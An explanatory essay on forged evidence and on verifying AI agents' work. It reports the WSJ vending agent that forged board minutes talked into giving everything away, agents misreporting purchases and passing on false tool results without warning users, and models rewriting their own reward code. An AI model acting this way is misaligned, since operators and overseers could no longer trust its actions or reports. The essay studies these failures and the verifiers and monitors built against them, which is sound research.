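Companies that sell identity checks publish many of the figures on injection attacks, and they can count only the attacks that somebody noticed. In an early official account, in February 2024, the Hong Kong police said that criminals had used eight stolen identity cards for 90 loan applications and 54 bank account registrations, and had used deepfakes at least 20 times to fool face recognition. The owners had reported all eight cards lost, so a lender with access to those reports would have had evidence that did not depend on the quality of the fake face. It is unclear whether the lenders had that access. The police figures also do not separate injected video from fakes shown to a real camera, and certified liveness tests would not fill that gap because they mostly cover fakes shown to a camera.

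In the best-known fraud on a video call, an employee at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video call with fake versions of the finance chief and other colleagues, and made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, or about US$25 million. According to the police, the fraudsters had prepared the footage in advance, and the people on screen mostly gave instructions and barely interacted with the employee. An unexpected question might therefore have exposed the fraud. So might a call to head office, which the employee contacted only after paying.

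In a similar case in Singapore in March 2025, a finance director sent more than US$499,000 after a Zoom call with people who looked like the company's executives. The director became suspicious when they asked for another $1.4 million, and the police in Singapore and Hong Kong recovered the first payment. In both cases, the victim treated the call as confirmation of the original message, although whoever sent the message had also arranged the call. A *liveness test* might have exposed the fake faces, but calling a number already on file would have worked even against an impostor who used no AI.

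### Frauds that nobody finds

These cases don't show that calling back prevents fraud. The victims had not called back before they paid, but that would also be true if hardly any company ever called back, including those that nobody attacked. To measure how much the check helps, a researcher would also need to know how many companies received a fake call, checked, and lost nothing, but a company has little reason to announce that it phoned its finance chief and found the request was false.

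Frauds that succeed completely are missing too. The clothing seller noticed a fake because the cuts were too neat and a bow had disappeared. A more convincing picture would have led to an ordinary refund and no newspaper story. Known cases therefore probably include too many clumsy fakes, which makes inspecting the submitted evidence look more effective than it is. Independent checks look rarer, and perhaps less useful, than they are because some of their successes are missing from the known cases.

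The Gujarat study avoids both problems because the engineers repeated readings chosen at random. A shop could copy the method. Suppose it randomly picks 200 refund claims that it has already approved, pays to collect the mugs, and finds that nine are undamaged. It would estimate that 4.5% of the claims it approves are false, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 8%. At $5 each, the collections would cost $1,000. That is more than the shop would recover from the individual claims, but it would learn how much fraud its normal checks miss.

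The estimate would still miss customers who broke a mug on purpose. Customers who had thrown theirs away could not take part, and if dishonest customers said they had done so more often than honest ones, the estimate would be too low.

### Two trials of an AI shopkeeper

Journalists have also tested whether AI agents that run small businesses accept forged documents. In mid-November 2025 the Wall Street Journal let an agent called Claudius run a vending machine in its newsroom. Claudius was a customised version of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. It ordered stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. Andon Labs, a startup that builds businesses run by AI, supplied the hardware and software.

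The machine was a cabinet with a fridge attached and a touchscreen for payment. The columnist Joanna Stern stocked it by hand, logged its contents and bolted a security camera to the top. The machine had no door locks or sensors, so Claudius depended on people to tell it what was inside. Claudius also made things up. One morning Stern found a colleague looking beside the machine for cash that Claudius claimed to have left there.

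The first version of Claudius used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It kept to its rules while only a few people could message it, but then nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. One of them, Katherine Long, spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a giveaway that was supposed to last a day. Another, Rob Barry, invented a company rule and told Claudius it had to stop charging to comply, so it cut every price to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then it had lost more than $1,000.

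After a week, Anthropic switched to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to supervise Claudius as its chief executive. For a while Claudius again refused discounts and special orders. Then Long sent it a PDF that appeared to show that the business was a Delaware public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the newspaper's staff. She added fake board minutes that named people in the Slack channel as directors. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's authority to approve decisions and temporarily stopped all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, who accepted the board's decision after the two agents discussed it, and everything was free again.

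Searching Delaware's public register of companies could have exposed the forgery. So could asking Anthropic or Andon Labs, which had set up the business and knew who was in charge. Messaging the supposed directors would have been a weaker check, since they were Long's colleagues and might have vouched for the forgery. The Wall Street Journal does not report that either agent tried any of these checks, or say whether they had the tools to look up a company.

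The supervisor added little protection because it had no independent source of information. Seymour heard about the board's decision from Claudius, which had heard about it from Long, so both agents were relying on the same forged papers when they agreed. A sensor on the shelf could have corrected a false belief about the stock, but it could not have shown whether a board had met.

Anthropic and Andon Labs instead said that Claudius's *context window*, the text a model can take into account at one time, may have filled up, making it easier to lose track of goals and rules. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, added that the model had fewer guardrails than the company's public versions. Either factor may have contributed, but the trial had no comparison run with a shorter history or stronger guardrails. It was also a stress test in which dozens of people were trying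 to make the agent fail, so it does not show how often ordinary customers would fool one.

In 2026 about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune tried to fool Vendo, a later agent from Andon Labs that was meant to buy essential items for people attending a conference in Arizona. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that an editor used Claude to write a fake letter on hotel letterhead. The letter named senior Fortune staff and told Vendo to treat a request as officially approved, but Vendo refused.

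The article gives no reason for the refusal, so it doesn't establish that Vendo had improved on Claudius at checking claims. Vendo may have noticed something wrong with the letter, had a rule against taking instructions from outsiders, or objected to the goods. It had already turned down requests for firearms, marijuana and edible insects, and Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, responded to the refusal by saying he was relieved that it was not easy to get illegal goods from AIs. The article does not mention Vendo contacting the hotel or the people named in the letter.

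One refusal also doesn't measure *sensitivity*, because an agent that rejects every letter would have rejected this one too. A better test would send the agent genuine and forged letters asking for the same harmless item and record whether it contacted the hotel before deciding. The two trials also used different tasks and forgeries, so we can't tell from them whether agents are getting better at handling forged documents.

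When dozens of requests arrived at once, Vendo also lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time. Until it placed those orders, an organiser who read its notes would have thought the items had been bought, but the suppliers would have had no record of the orders.

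## Experiments on checking AI agents' work by querying the environment

Like Vendo's notes, any AI agent's report that a task is done can be wrong. A verifier agent can judge the record (the original agent's report, its action log and the screenshots it saw) or query the *environment* (the computer, phone, database or network where that agent worked).

### What the record leaves out

Whether a task succeeded may depend on a file, a setting or a database row that no screenshot shows. *PRORE* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent told to take two photos with a phone. The screenshots do not show whether two new photos reached the gallery, so even a person could not judge the result from them.

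A log can also look clean because many tools carry out any properly formed request without returning an error, even if the company's policy forbids it. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied this on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers and can change a database of bookings. Their agent ran on gpt-4o-mini, an old and inexpensive model, and failed about 70% of 250 trials. In 78% of the failures, the final database was wrong but no tool had returned an error. For instance, an agent might request a cancellation that the fare rules forbid. The tool would cancel the booking, and the agent could report success.

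The record of an agent's work can also be too weak to support a true claim. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026) had agents configure small networks of routers, where one router may accept a command even though the resulting route never reaches the others. The researchers replayed 45 recorded command sequences on fresh networks, and 32 achieved the goal. A method that saw only the commands and their immediate results accepted none of the 45. The researchers' system, EvidenceNet, queried the routers after the changes and accepted exactly the 32 successes. The first method had no evidence about the network's final state, so this result measures the value of the extra evidence, not the skill of the judge.

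### Judges that see only the record

Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, tested multimodal models as judges of about 1,300 agent runs in web browsers and on desktop computers. The judges accepted 80% to 96% of the successful runs, but the share of failures they detected ranged from 34% for Gemini 2.5 Lite to 78% for GPT-5. Andrade and colleagues call this tendency to approve an agent's work *agreement bias*. In one case, an agent that had to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind put the first search result in the basket without sorting by price or checking out, and the judge approved.

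Majority votes and changes to the scoring instructions did little to reduce the bias. Longer reasoning helped somewhat, and using a judge from a different model family was not enough. A two-step method worked better. The judge first describes what a good run would look like, knowing only the task and the opening screenshot, and then sees the agent's actions. This raised the share of failures detected by up to 25 percentage points.

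Some of that gain comes only from greater strictness. With the two-step method, GPT-5's d′, a measure of how well it tells success from failure, rises from about 1.9 to 2.2. Gemini 2.5 Lite's d′ stays at about 1.3, and it catches more failures mainly because it rejects more runs overall, including successful ones.

Zhang, Huang and Qiu also tested whether a model detects defective evidence. They took six dossiers of router observations from successful tasks and made four altered copies of each. One copy contained an outdated snapshot, one attributed output to a command outside the agreed checks, one contained an observation that a later observation contradicted, and one presented a monitoring summary as raw router output. Two verifiers, running on GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, judged every dossier three times. Both accepted all six originals and all 24 altered copies every time, so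 consulting a second model would not have caught any defect the first one missed.

A simple rule-based checker accepted the originals and rejected all 24 altered copies, but the researchers had written it for exactly these four defects. The verifiers missed that the altered dossiers no longer proved success, but they did not approve failed work, because the tasks behind the dossiers had succeeded.

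The strongest design that relies on the record alone is the Universal Verifier, which Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, built for web tasks. It works roughly as follows:

1. It writes a list of separate success criteria from the task alone, before it sees what the agent did.
2. It scores every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones.
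3. It compares the agent's claims with the screenshots and believes the screenshots where they conflict.
4. It looks for side effects that nobody requested, such as an extra item in the basket.
5. It scores the agent's conduct, and decides separately whether the user's goal was met.

The last step matters when, for example, a login page blocks an agent that has done everything right. Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier's decisions about whether the user's goal was met with human labels for two sets of 140 and 106 runs.

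| Verifier | Failures accepted (first set / second set) | Successes rejected (first set / second set) |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebJudge | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| Universal Verifier | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

The Universal Verifier rarely approves a failure, but it rejects about a third of real successes. Its strictness is not the only difference, because it also separates successes from failures better than WebJudge does, with a d′ of about 2.8 on the first set compared with 1.2. When Rosset and colleagues ran the two older judges on GPT-5.2, the same model the Universal Verifier used, the judges accepted fewer failures but rejected more successes.

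They also measured agreement with people using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The verifier's κ was 0.64 on the first set and 0.58 on the second, where the human annotators' agreement with each other was 0.53 to 0.57. However, the annotators, like the verifier, worked from the recorded runs. If a task depended on a file that no screenshot showed, both could make the same mistake, and it would count as agreement. This matters less for web tasks whose results appear on the page than for changes to a computer that don't appear on the screen.

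### Sending the verifier into the environment

Dai and colleagues' system, ProRe, gathers new evidence after the agent has finished. A general-purpose model reads the original task and sets a *probing task*. If the original task was to take two photos, the probing task is to find newly taken photos. A second agent, which is good at operating phones, carries out the probing task and summarises both the original run and its own findings as short claims. The general-purpose model then compares the two sets of claims to judge the original run.

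This approach depends on checking being easier than doing. Dai and colleagues tested this on three benchmarks by giving one phone agent both checking tasks and tasks that required it to create or change something. On average, its success rate was 23.8 percentage points higher on the checking tasks, and it needed about half as many steps. An agent only has to reach the right page to see whether a file is gone, but it must get a series of actions right to make a change.

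Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, argue that ProRe relies too heavily on probes and neglects evidence already in the record. Their verifier, VAGEN, starts with the record and probes only if the record leaves the answer open. Before it starts, another model summarises the agent's actions and what it observed. The summary leaves out the agent's plans and intentions, which may contain mistakes. VAGEN then has up to three stages:

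1. **Final screen.** It looks at the last screenshot and the summary of actions. If these clearly show success or failure, it stops.
2. **Earlier screens.** If they do not, it uses the summary to choose earlier screenshots and inspects those.
3. **Probes.** If the answer is still unclear, it runs shell commands or Python code, or operates the interface itself. If the task was to buy a book, for instance, it can open the shop's order page and look for the purchase.

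Cui and colleagues tested VAGEN on 361 desktop tasks from the benchmark OSWorld-Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the tasks, and every verifier in the comparison ran on the same model. The accuracy figures below measure agreement with human labels. The last two columns are calculated from the reported precision and recall.

| Verifier | Evidence | Accuracy | Failed runs accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
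| FullTrajEval | All actions and the last 15 screenshots | 84.7% | 24% | 2.0 |
| ProRe | Mainly probes | 87.3% | 19% | 2.2 |
| VAGEN | The record, then probes if needed | 92.9% | 11% | 2.9 |

The order was the same for runs by a much weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, with accuracies of 85.3%, 88.4% and 93.4%. On the phone benchmark AndroidWorld, VAGEN led ProRe by only 1.7 points, or about two tasks, on Claude's runs.

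OSWorld-Verified comes with scripts that probe the computer after each task to check the result. Two human annotators agreed that these scripts had wrongly failed 34 of Claude's runs, and their labels corrected the errors. One script rejected a photo of Mount Hua because the agent had named the file "Mount Huashan.jpg", which was not on the script's list of names. A check can therefore probe the environment accurately and still produce the wrong verdict because its author defined success too narrowly.

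### How much the record and the probes each contribute

The comparison above does not isolate the value of probing, because VAGEN could choose from all the screenshots while FullTrajEval saw only the last 15. To isolate it, Cui and colleagues removed parts of VAGEN and retested it. They scored these versions against the benchmark's scripts because human labels were too expensive, so the accuracies are lower than those in the previous table.

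| Version of VAGEN | Accuracy on Claude's runs | Accuracy on UI-TARS's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 83.1% | 85.0% |
| Cannot look up earlier screenshots | 80.5% | 82.2% |
| Cannot probe at all | 78.5% | 79.2% |
| Can run commands and code, but not operate the interface | 79.4% | 80.9% |
| Can operate the interface, but not run commands or code | 82.0% | 84.5% |

Both sources of evidence contribute, but the probes contribute more. Most of the probes' value comes from operating the interface, since removing shell commands and Python lowered the score by at most about one point. Without earlier screenshots, VAGEN also needed more steps to reach a verdict (21.3 on average instead of 17.4), because it had to probe for information that the record could have provided. The gaps are fairly small. A difference of 2.6 points on 361 tasks is about nine tasks, and Cui and colleagues report no confidence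 intervals.

Probing also takes many steps. VAGEN took 17.4 steps to check runs that had taken Claude 28.5 steps on average, so checking the work took more than half as many steps as doing it. VAGEN needed only 6.4 steps without probes. ProRe needed 25.2 steps.

### Using the verdicts to train and select

Developers can use a verifier's verdict as a *reward*, the signal in reinforcement learning that makes an agent more likely to repeat what it did. False approvals are especially harmful here because they train the agent to do things that only look like success. Cui and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on about 6,000 synthetic computer tasks, with 16 attempts at each, and repeated the training with different verifiers. Before this training, the agent succeeded on 22.4% of OSWorld-Verified tasks. With VAGEN supplying the reward, it reached 34.3%, 3.8 percentage points more than with ProRe.

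This is better evidence of VAGEN's usefulness than accuracy alone, because the trained agent had to complete tasks and not just satisfy VAGEN. But Cui and colleagues report one result for each verifier, and the lead over ProRe amounts to about 14 tasks, so repeated training runs might give a somewhat different gap. VAGEN itself did not learn anything in this experiment. (SmartSnap, by contrast, trains a single agent both to do a task and to gather proof that it succeeded.)

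A verifier can also select the best of several attempts. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability *p*, and the verifier judges successes and failures correctly with the same probability *a*. If the agent makes many attempts and submits one that the verifier approved, the chance that the submitted attempt is a success approaches

*pa* ÷ [*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)].

If an agent that succeeds 40% of the time retries until the verifier accepts its work, its final success rate is about 79% with a verifier that is 85% accurate and 90% with one that is 93% accurate. As with repeated challenges, the gain depends on the verifier's errors being independent across attempts.

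### Verdicts that come with evidence

A user can't tell from a verdict alone whether the verifier checked anything. Two systems from 2026 also return their evidence so that others can examine it.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits verification among six roles that a language model fills in separate sessions. One role turns the agent's run into a list of claims. Another sets the requirements for the finished work. It sees only the task and basic facts about the starting state, so the agent's account cannot lower the standard. Other roles propose checks, run them in a captured copy of the environment and review the results.

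Each requirement specifies whether the verifier can rely on evidence from the "record" or needs evidence from the "world", meaning the delivered files and programs themselves. Ordinary software then calculates the verdict from fixed rules. If only the record supports the final result, the verdict is "unverified". The verifier saves the checks in a certificate that another person or program can replay.

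Sun and colleagues tested Agent-as-a-Verifier on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with five recorded attempts at each task. On 36 tasks the attempts included both successes and failures, so a verifier's choice could affect the result. Agent-as-a-Verifier ranked a successful attempt first on 30 of these tasks, compared with 24 for a judge that used the same model but saw only the transcript. These counts include ties for first place, which helps any method that gives several attempts the same verdict. Agent-as-a-Verifier also takes tens of minutes to produce a certificate for each attempt, whereas the transcript judge makes each comparison in seconds.

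In one case the verifier found an error that the benchmark had missed. The task was to write a fast program for a calculation on matrices, which are grids of numbers. The benchmark gave one attempt full marks, but the verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one for which the program's answer broke the rule stated in the task. Anyone can run the program on that matrix and see the failure, which makes this result much more useful than a low score with no explanation.

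*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents the second system, Sauron, which is designed for long office tasks. An investigator queries the final state and the *trace*, the log of the agent's tool calls and their results. It must cite a source for every claim. A separate checker then fetches the source and tests whether it supports the claim, and the verdict may rest only on claims that pass.

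Suppose a user asks an agent to update a household budget. The saved report gives the month's Amazon spending as $1,147, but the trace shows that the account lookup returned $1,832.48. Neither source looks suspicious by itself, so Sauron finds the error only by comparing them. Some requirements concern how the agent worked, such as whether it checked a bank account before reporting a total. The final state may not show this, so probing the environment cannot replace reading the trace.

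Sauron scored an F1 of 0.96 on 2,586 human-labelled criteria. F1 combines the share of real failures that a verifier finds with the share of its reported failures that are real, and a perfect score is 1. The next-best verifier, Gandalf, which inspects the state but not the trace, scored 0.92. On a smaller set of criteria, Sauron's F1 fell by 0.15 when it could read only the state.

Sanayei and colleagues also planted faults in 637 runs and paired each with a clean version. Sauron detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean runs. Gandalf detected 74% with 7% false alarms, even with the full trace. Access to both sources is therefore not enough unless the verifier compares them. The planted faults came from templates, and an agent trying to hide a failure might leave fewer signs.

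### When the agent can change what the verifier reads

All these systems assume that querying the environment gives a true answer, but the agent has just been working in that environment and may have changed it. In two of Agent-as-a-Verifier's six wrong choices, the verifier approved a failed attempt because it had compared the result with data the agent had written. In one of these, the agent had to recover a damaged database and repaired it wrongly, and the verifier then used the repaired database as the standard of correctness. Sun and colleagues tried a stronger model, which fixed some other errors but repeated this one. The shop's database entry, which a chatbot had filled in, had the same flaw.

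This can happen without any intent to deceive, but a capable agent under pressure to show good results might also change the evidence on purpose. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this problem with an imaginary vault. An AI system operates the vault to protect a diamond, and the owner checks on the diamond through a camera. The camera shows a diamond if the system keeps it safe, but also if a thief takes it and puts a picture of it in front of the lens. Training that rewards reassuring footage therefore rewards both outcomes equally. Adding a second camera helps only if it is hard to fool both.

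Christiano and colleagues therefore ask how to make the system report the information it has about the diamond, including facts that no camera shows. But a system could learn to give whatever answer a person would infer from the footage, and its answers would match those of an honest system in every case that people can check.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tests language models on this problem using four text datasets in which several measurements indicate whether an outcome occurred. In some examples, every measurement is positive although the outcome did not occur. A detector has to find these after learning from easier examples without tampering. The paper's methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell well short of the best possible scores.

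Researchers arranged the tampering in these datasets. A year later, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024) reported tampering by the models themselves. Denison's team trained models on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious forms of cheating. In a small share of later trials, the models rewrote the code that calculated their own reward, although no earlier task had trained them to do so.

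One defence is to control where and when evidence is collected. In EvidenceNet, agents cannot write or edit evidence records. Ordinary software sends each query to the right router and labels the answer with its source and a counter that goes up after every configuration change, so an answer with an old counter value is stale. Zhang, Huang and Qiu tested this with 27 dossiers whose contents looked satisfactory but came from the wrong router, belonged to a different record or predated a fault. EvidenceNet rejected all 27, while a method that judged only the contents accepted them all, including nine for networks that no longer worked.

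The defence depends on routers reporting their state truthfully, which Zhang, Huang and Qiu assume. They note that a signature would show which router issued a report, but not whether the report is true. A verifier that trusts its tools' output would therefore accept a false report. The researchers recommend independent observations for critical properties. To check the shop's refund agent, a verifier would read the bank's ledger instead of the shop's copy, because the agent can edit only the copy.

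### Probes that change what they measure

A verifier can also damage the evidence by accident. For example, opening a message to check whether it is still unread marks it as read. A verifier that can operate the whole interface could finish an incomplete task by mistake and then report it as done.

Cui and colleagues respond by restricting VAGEN to read-only actions. Several checks can then run one after another on the same computer and vote on the verdict, without anyone restoring the computer in between. VAGEN was only slightly less accurate in this test without the restriction, which suggests that it rarely alters important evidence even when it can. However, the restriction relies on a prompt instruction and a second model that reviews the actions, so VAGEN could still change the system if both models made a mistake. Cui and colleagues recommend running such verifiers in an isolated environment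 with limited permissions.

Developers can limit the verifier more firmly by giving it a fixed set of queries instead of the full interface. *OpenComputer* (2026) pairs each application with a small program that reads the application's state and returns it in structured form. It tests these programs against the real application, because an unreliable query would give misleading rewards.

A verifier can also probe a copy of the environment, as Agent-as-a-Verifier does. This lets it run programs and try unusual inputs without affecting the original. But a copy contains only what somebody captured. On two of the 36 Terminal-Bench tasks, Agent-as-a-Verifier could not run the decisive checks in its copy. For one of these tasks, it needed an image-analysis model that the isolated environment could not run. A verifier also cannot copy a bank or an airline for each check.

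Some checks are more useful before the agent acts, since a later check can detect a wrongful cancellation but not prevent it. Reddy and colleagues put four simple rules between the airline agent and its tools. Whenever the agent tried to change the database, the rules read the relevant records and blocked changes that broke the airline's policy. The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger set of new trials showed almost the same gain. The rules also worked in a task where the customer gives a false time to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the rules handled it correctly in all 16 trials, while those without them succeeded at most once in 16.

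The benefit depends on the tools and on the quality of each rule. In retail tasks, where the tools already refuse forbidden requests, similar rules did not help. In an audit of the airline rules, the cancellation rule blocked the agent 161 times, always correctly, and accounted for nearly all the improvement. The baggage rule read the same database but encoded the policy badly, and 40 of its 42 blocks stopped changes the agent should have made.

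## Experiments on how far AI agents trust what their tools return

An agent that queries a ledger or a courier's records still has to decide how much to trust the answer. In several 2026 experiments, researchers gave agents false or incomplete answers through the agents' tools. The agents in the results below had no special training to doubt their tools.

### How often agents repeat a false result

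Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models three kinds of tool and altered what the tools returned:

- **Web search.** Agents answered 418 factual questions. Another model rewrote the search results to support a plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor instead of the current one.
- **Sub-agent.** Agents had to summarise documents and could delegate the reading to a second agent. This sub-agent returned a five-sentence summary in which a false claim replaced one of the main claims.
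- **Code executor.** Agents solved 300 arithmetic problems by writing and running short programs. The executor multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor of up to 2, and in half of the problems it also reversed the sign.

The adoption rate counts only cases in which the false content reached the agent. Yang and colleagues also measured an *override rate*, the adoption rate on items that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The table shows averages over the 14 models.

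| Tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Agents sometimes repeated even absurd results. When the search results contained the answer to a different question, such as "11" as the name of the German chancellor, agents repeated it 12.6% of the time. When the executor's numbers were wrong by a factor of 2 to 101, agents reported them 24.5% of the time.

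However, preferring a tool's answer to one's own is often reasonable. Suppose a search tool is right 95% of the time, a model's memory is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If they disagree and one of them is right, the chance that it is the tool is (0.95 × 0.20) ÷ (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80), or 83%. Memory also goes out of date, so some of the overrides in search were sensible decisions based on bad evidence. This defence is weaker for unchanging facts, but the override rate for those was still 54%. Without a tool, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading the altered results.

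A working code executor is also more reliable than a model's own arithmetic, but a simple test would have exposed the fault in this one. The executor changed every number by the same factor throughout a problem, so an agent that ran 1 + 1 would have got something other than 2. The models could also recognise many of the errors. When Yang and colleagues put the same wrong numbers in the user's message, six models repeated them only 1.8% of the time, compared with 40.2% when the numbers came from the executor. The two conditions also differed in whether the model had a tool to rely on, which may explain much of the gap.

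Frontier models did somewhat better but had the same weakness. On 90 of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 had adoption rates of 49% to 59% and override rates of 33% to 40%. Each model answered each question only once, so the individual figures are rough. For example, the 95% confidence interval for Sonnet 5's override rate is 14% to 55%.

Errors can do more damage when a task needs several tools. Six models had to look up a literary fact and use it in a calculation. The models solved over 98% of the problems with correct tools, but only 20% to 26% when both tools returned false content.

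The study's highest override rate, 92%, is less informative than it looks. It comes from multiple-choice questions about long texts that the agent could read only through a sub-agent's report. Without the report, the models got 40% right, and random guessing would get 25%, so some of the correct answers that the report overrode were probably lucky guesses.

### Doubts that do not reach the user

Some agents noticed the conflict but still passed on the false content. Yang and colleagues could read the full reasoning of two Qwen models. In the code-executor test, these models mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of the runs in which they reported a false number, and wrote out the correct number in 73% and 64% of those runs. But one model never warned the user in 355 such runs, and the other warned the user in only 12 of 173.

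The figures for correct numbers are stronger evidence than those for conflicts, because "conflict" in this analysis includes complaints about rounding or formatting. Conflicts appear in under 15% of the GPT models' available reasoning, but the provider releases only summaries, so the full reasoning may contain more.

Across all the models, only 4.2% of the search and code-executor answers that repeated false content included a warning to the user. Most of the warnings came from Muse-Glimmer-30B, which included a warning in about half of its search answers that repeated a falsehood. Excluding that model, the share is 1.5%.

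Yang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of three models, recorded just after the executor returned a result. The classifiers distinguished correct results from corrupted ones almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.993, although the models had accepted both. This shows that the activations differed, but not that the models could have used the difference to correct their answers.

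Failing to report the discrepancy matters more than deciding to trust the tool, because a user who reads only "412" has no reason to investigate. Reporting "the executor returned 412, but I get 206" would give the user that reason.

### Instructions, labels and withheld results

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to be careful. Yang and colleagues added one of three instructions to the prompts of six models. The table shows the adoption rates.

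| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare the result with prior knowledge | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify conflicting results with a further call | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Report conflicts to the user | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

The instruction to compare had the largest effect on search and the sub-agent, but it also made agents reject some correct results. When the search tool worked, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 90.9%, almost entirely because one model, Qwen3-30B, fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. The instruction to verify barely changed accuracy when the tools returned correct results.

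The small drop from 75.4% to 70.0% is weak evidence that verification is of little use. The agents had no *independent channel* to consult. Their follow-up searches went through the same corrupted tool, so an agent that followed the instruction perfectly would still have received the false answer. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) describes a better test, in which a tool returns a false result but the agent can still open the correct source table. The paper also warns against counting extra tool calls as recovery, because an agent may just repeat the calculation or look at irrelevant rows.

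Labels on the search results had a similarly small effect. When every result was labeled "Low" reliability and the prompt included an instruction to consider the label, the adoption rate fell from 75.4% to 70.3%. With "High" it was 74.9%. The rate was about 72% whether the label named Reuters or Reddit as the source. Without the instruction, none of the labels had a clear effect. Yang and colleagues also tried further training, which brought limited gains.

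*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) also reports that prompting agents to be sceptical helps only modestly, and that persistently misleading tools can leave agents worse off than having no tool feedback.

A firmer approach takes the decision whether to trust a result away from the model. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tests this in the *harness*, the ordinary software that runs an agent's tool calls. When a service silently returned bad data, unprotected agents gave wrong answers in 74.0% of cases, and attaching a warning to suspect results barely changed the rate. When the harness withheld any result that broke an exact rule, wrong answers fell to 1.7%. However, the agents mostly gave no answer instead of finding the right one, and the method needs a rule that no correct result can break.

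### Errors that come without an error message

Tools in everyday use also time out, disappear or change their settings, and they usually report an error when they do. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared these reported errors with silent ones. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks in simulated systems for jobs such as trading and booking travel. In each faulty run, one tool call either failed with an error message or returned a plausible wrong value, for instance a number off by 20% to 60% or a list missing an item.

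Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of cases with an error message but only 58.8% of cases with a silent wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where nothing was wrong. If agents accept every result they don't question, their sensitivity (d′) is about 2.0 for announced errors and 0.8 for silent ones, so their apparent vigilance comes in large part from reading error messages.

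Three of the six models were reasoning versions of the other three. The reasoning versions noticed problems less often, by 9 percentage points on average, though the gap varied a lot between model families. Kraishan counted a problem as noticed only if the agent wrote something about it, so the reasoning versions may have had doubts they did not express, as the Qwen models did in Yang and colleagues' study.

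Kraishan also told two models to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. This made no measurable difference. The share of silent errors they noticed went from 60.6% to 59.6%.

Incomplete data is especially likely to mislead agents. In Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, four agents worked with real files and databases, and every task had another way to reach the answer. When a tool silently returned only part of the data, 38% of runs ended with a confident wrong answer. When the system denied access to a file, 15% did, and most agents reported that they could not finish. In one case, an agent received half of the rows and reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue. The true total was $48,750.

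To confirm that the content of the result caused this, Kaynar and colleagues kept the fault at the same point in each task and changed only what the tool returned. When the tool returned misleading partial data, the agents gave wrong answers in 35% of runs and explicitly refused in 16%. Telling the agents never to make up data reduced wrong answers after most announced errors, but not after partial data.

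Kaynar and colleagues also added a monitor, a stronger model with software that compares an agent's answer with the tools' outputs. It cut wrong answers from 17% to 11% overall, but only from 38% to 32% when a tool returned partial data. The monitor usually intervened only after an error message, and partial data came without one. Comparing the answer with the tools' outputs would not have shown that the $32,000 total was wrong, because the total matched the rows the agent had received. A row count from a different tool could have revealed that rows were missing.

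### Whether stronger models defer less

The evidence is mixed on whether this problem goes away as models improve. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) found that it grew with model size among small models. Their agents sorted academic papers by subject and could consult a graph neural network, a separate model trained to predict a paper's subject from a network of citations. The agents ran on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. An agent with 1.5 billion parameters gave the same answer as the graph neural network 60% of the time, compared with 97% for 3 billion parameters and 98% for 7 billion.

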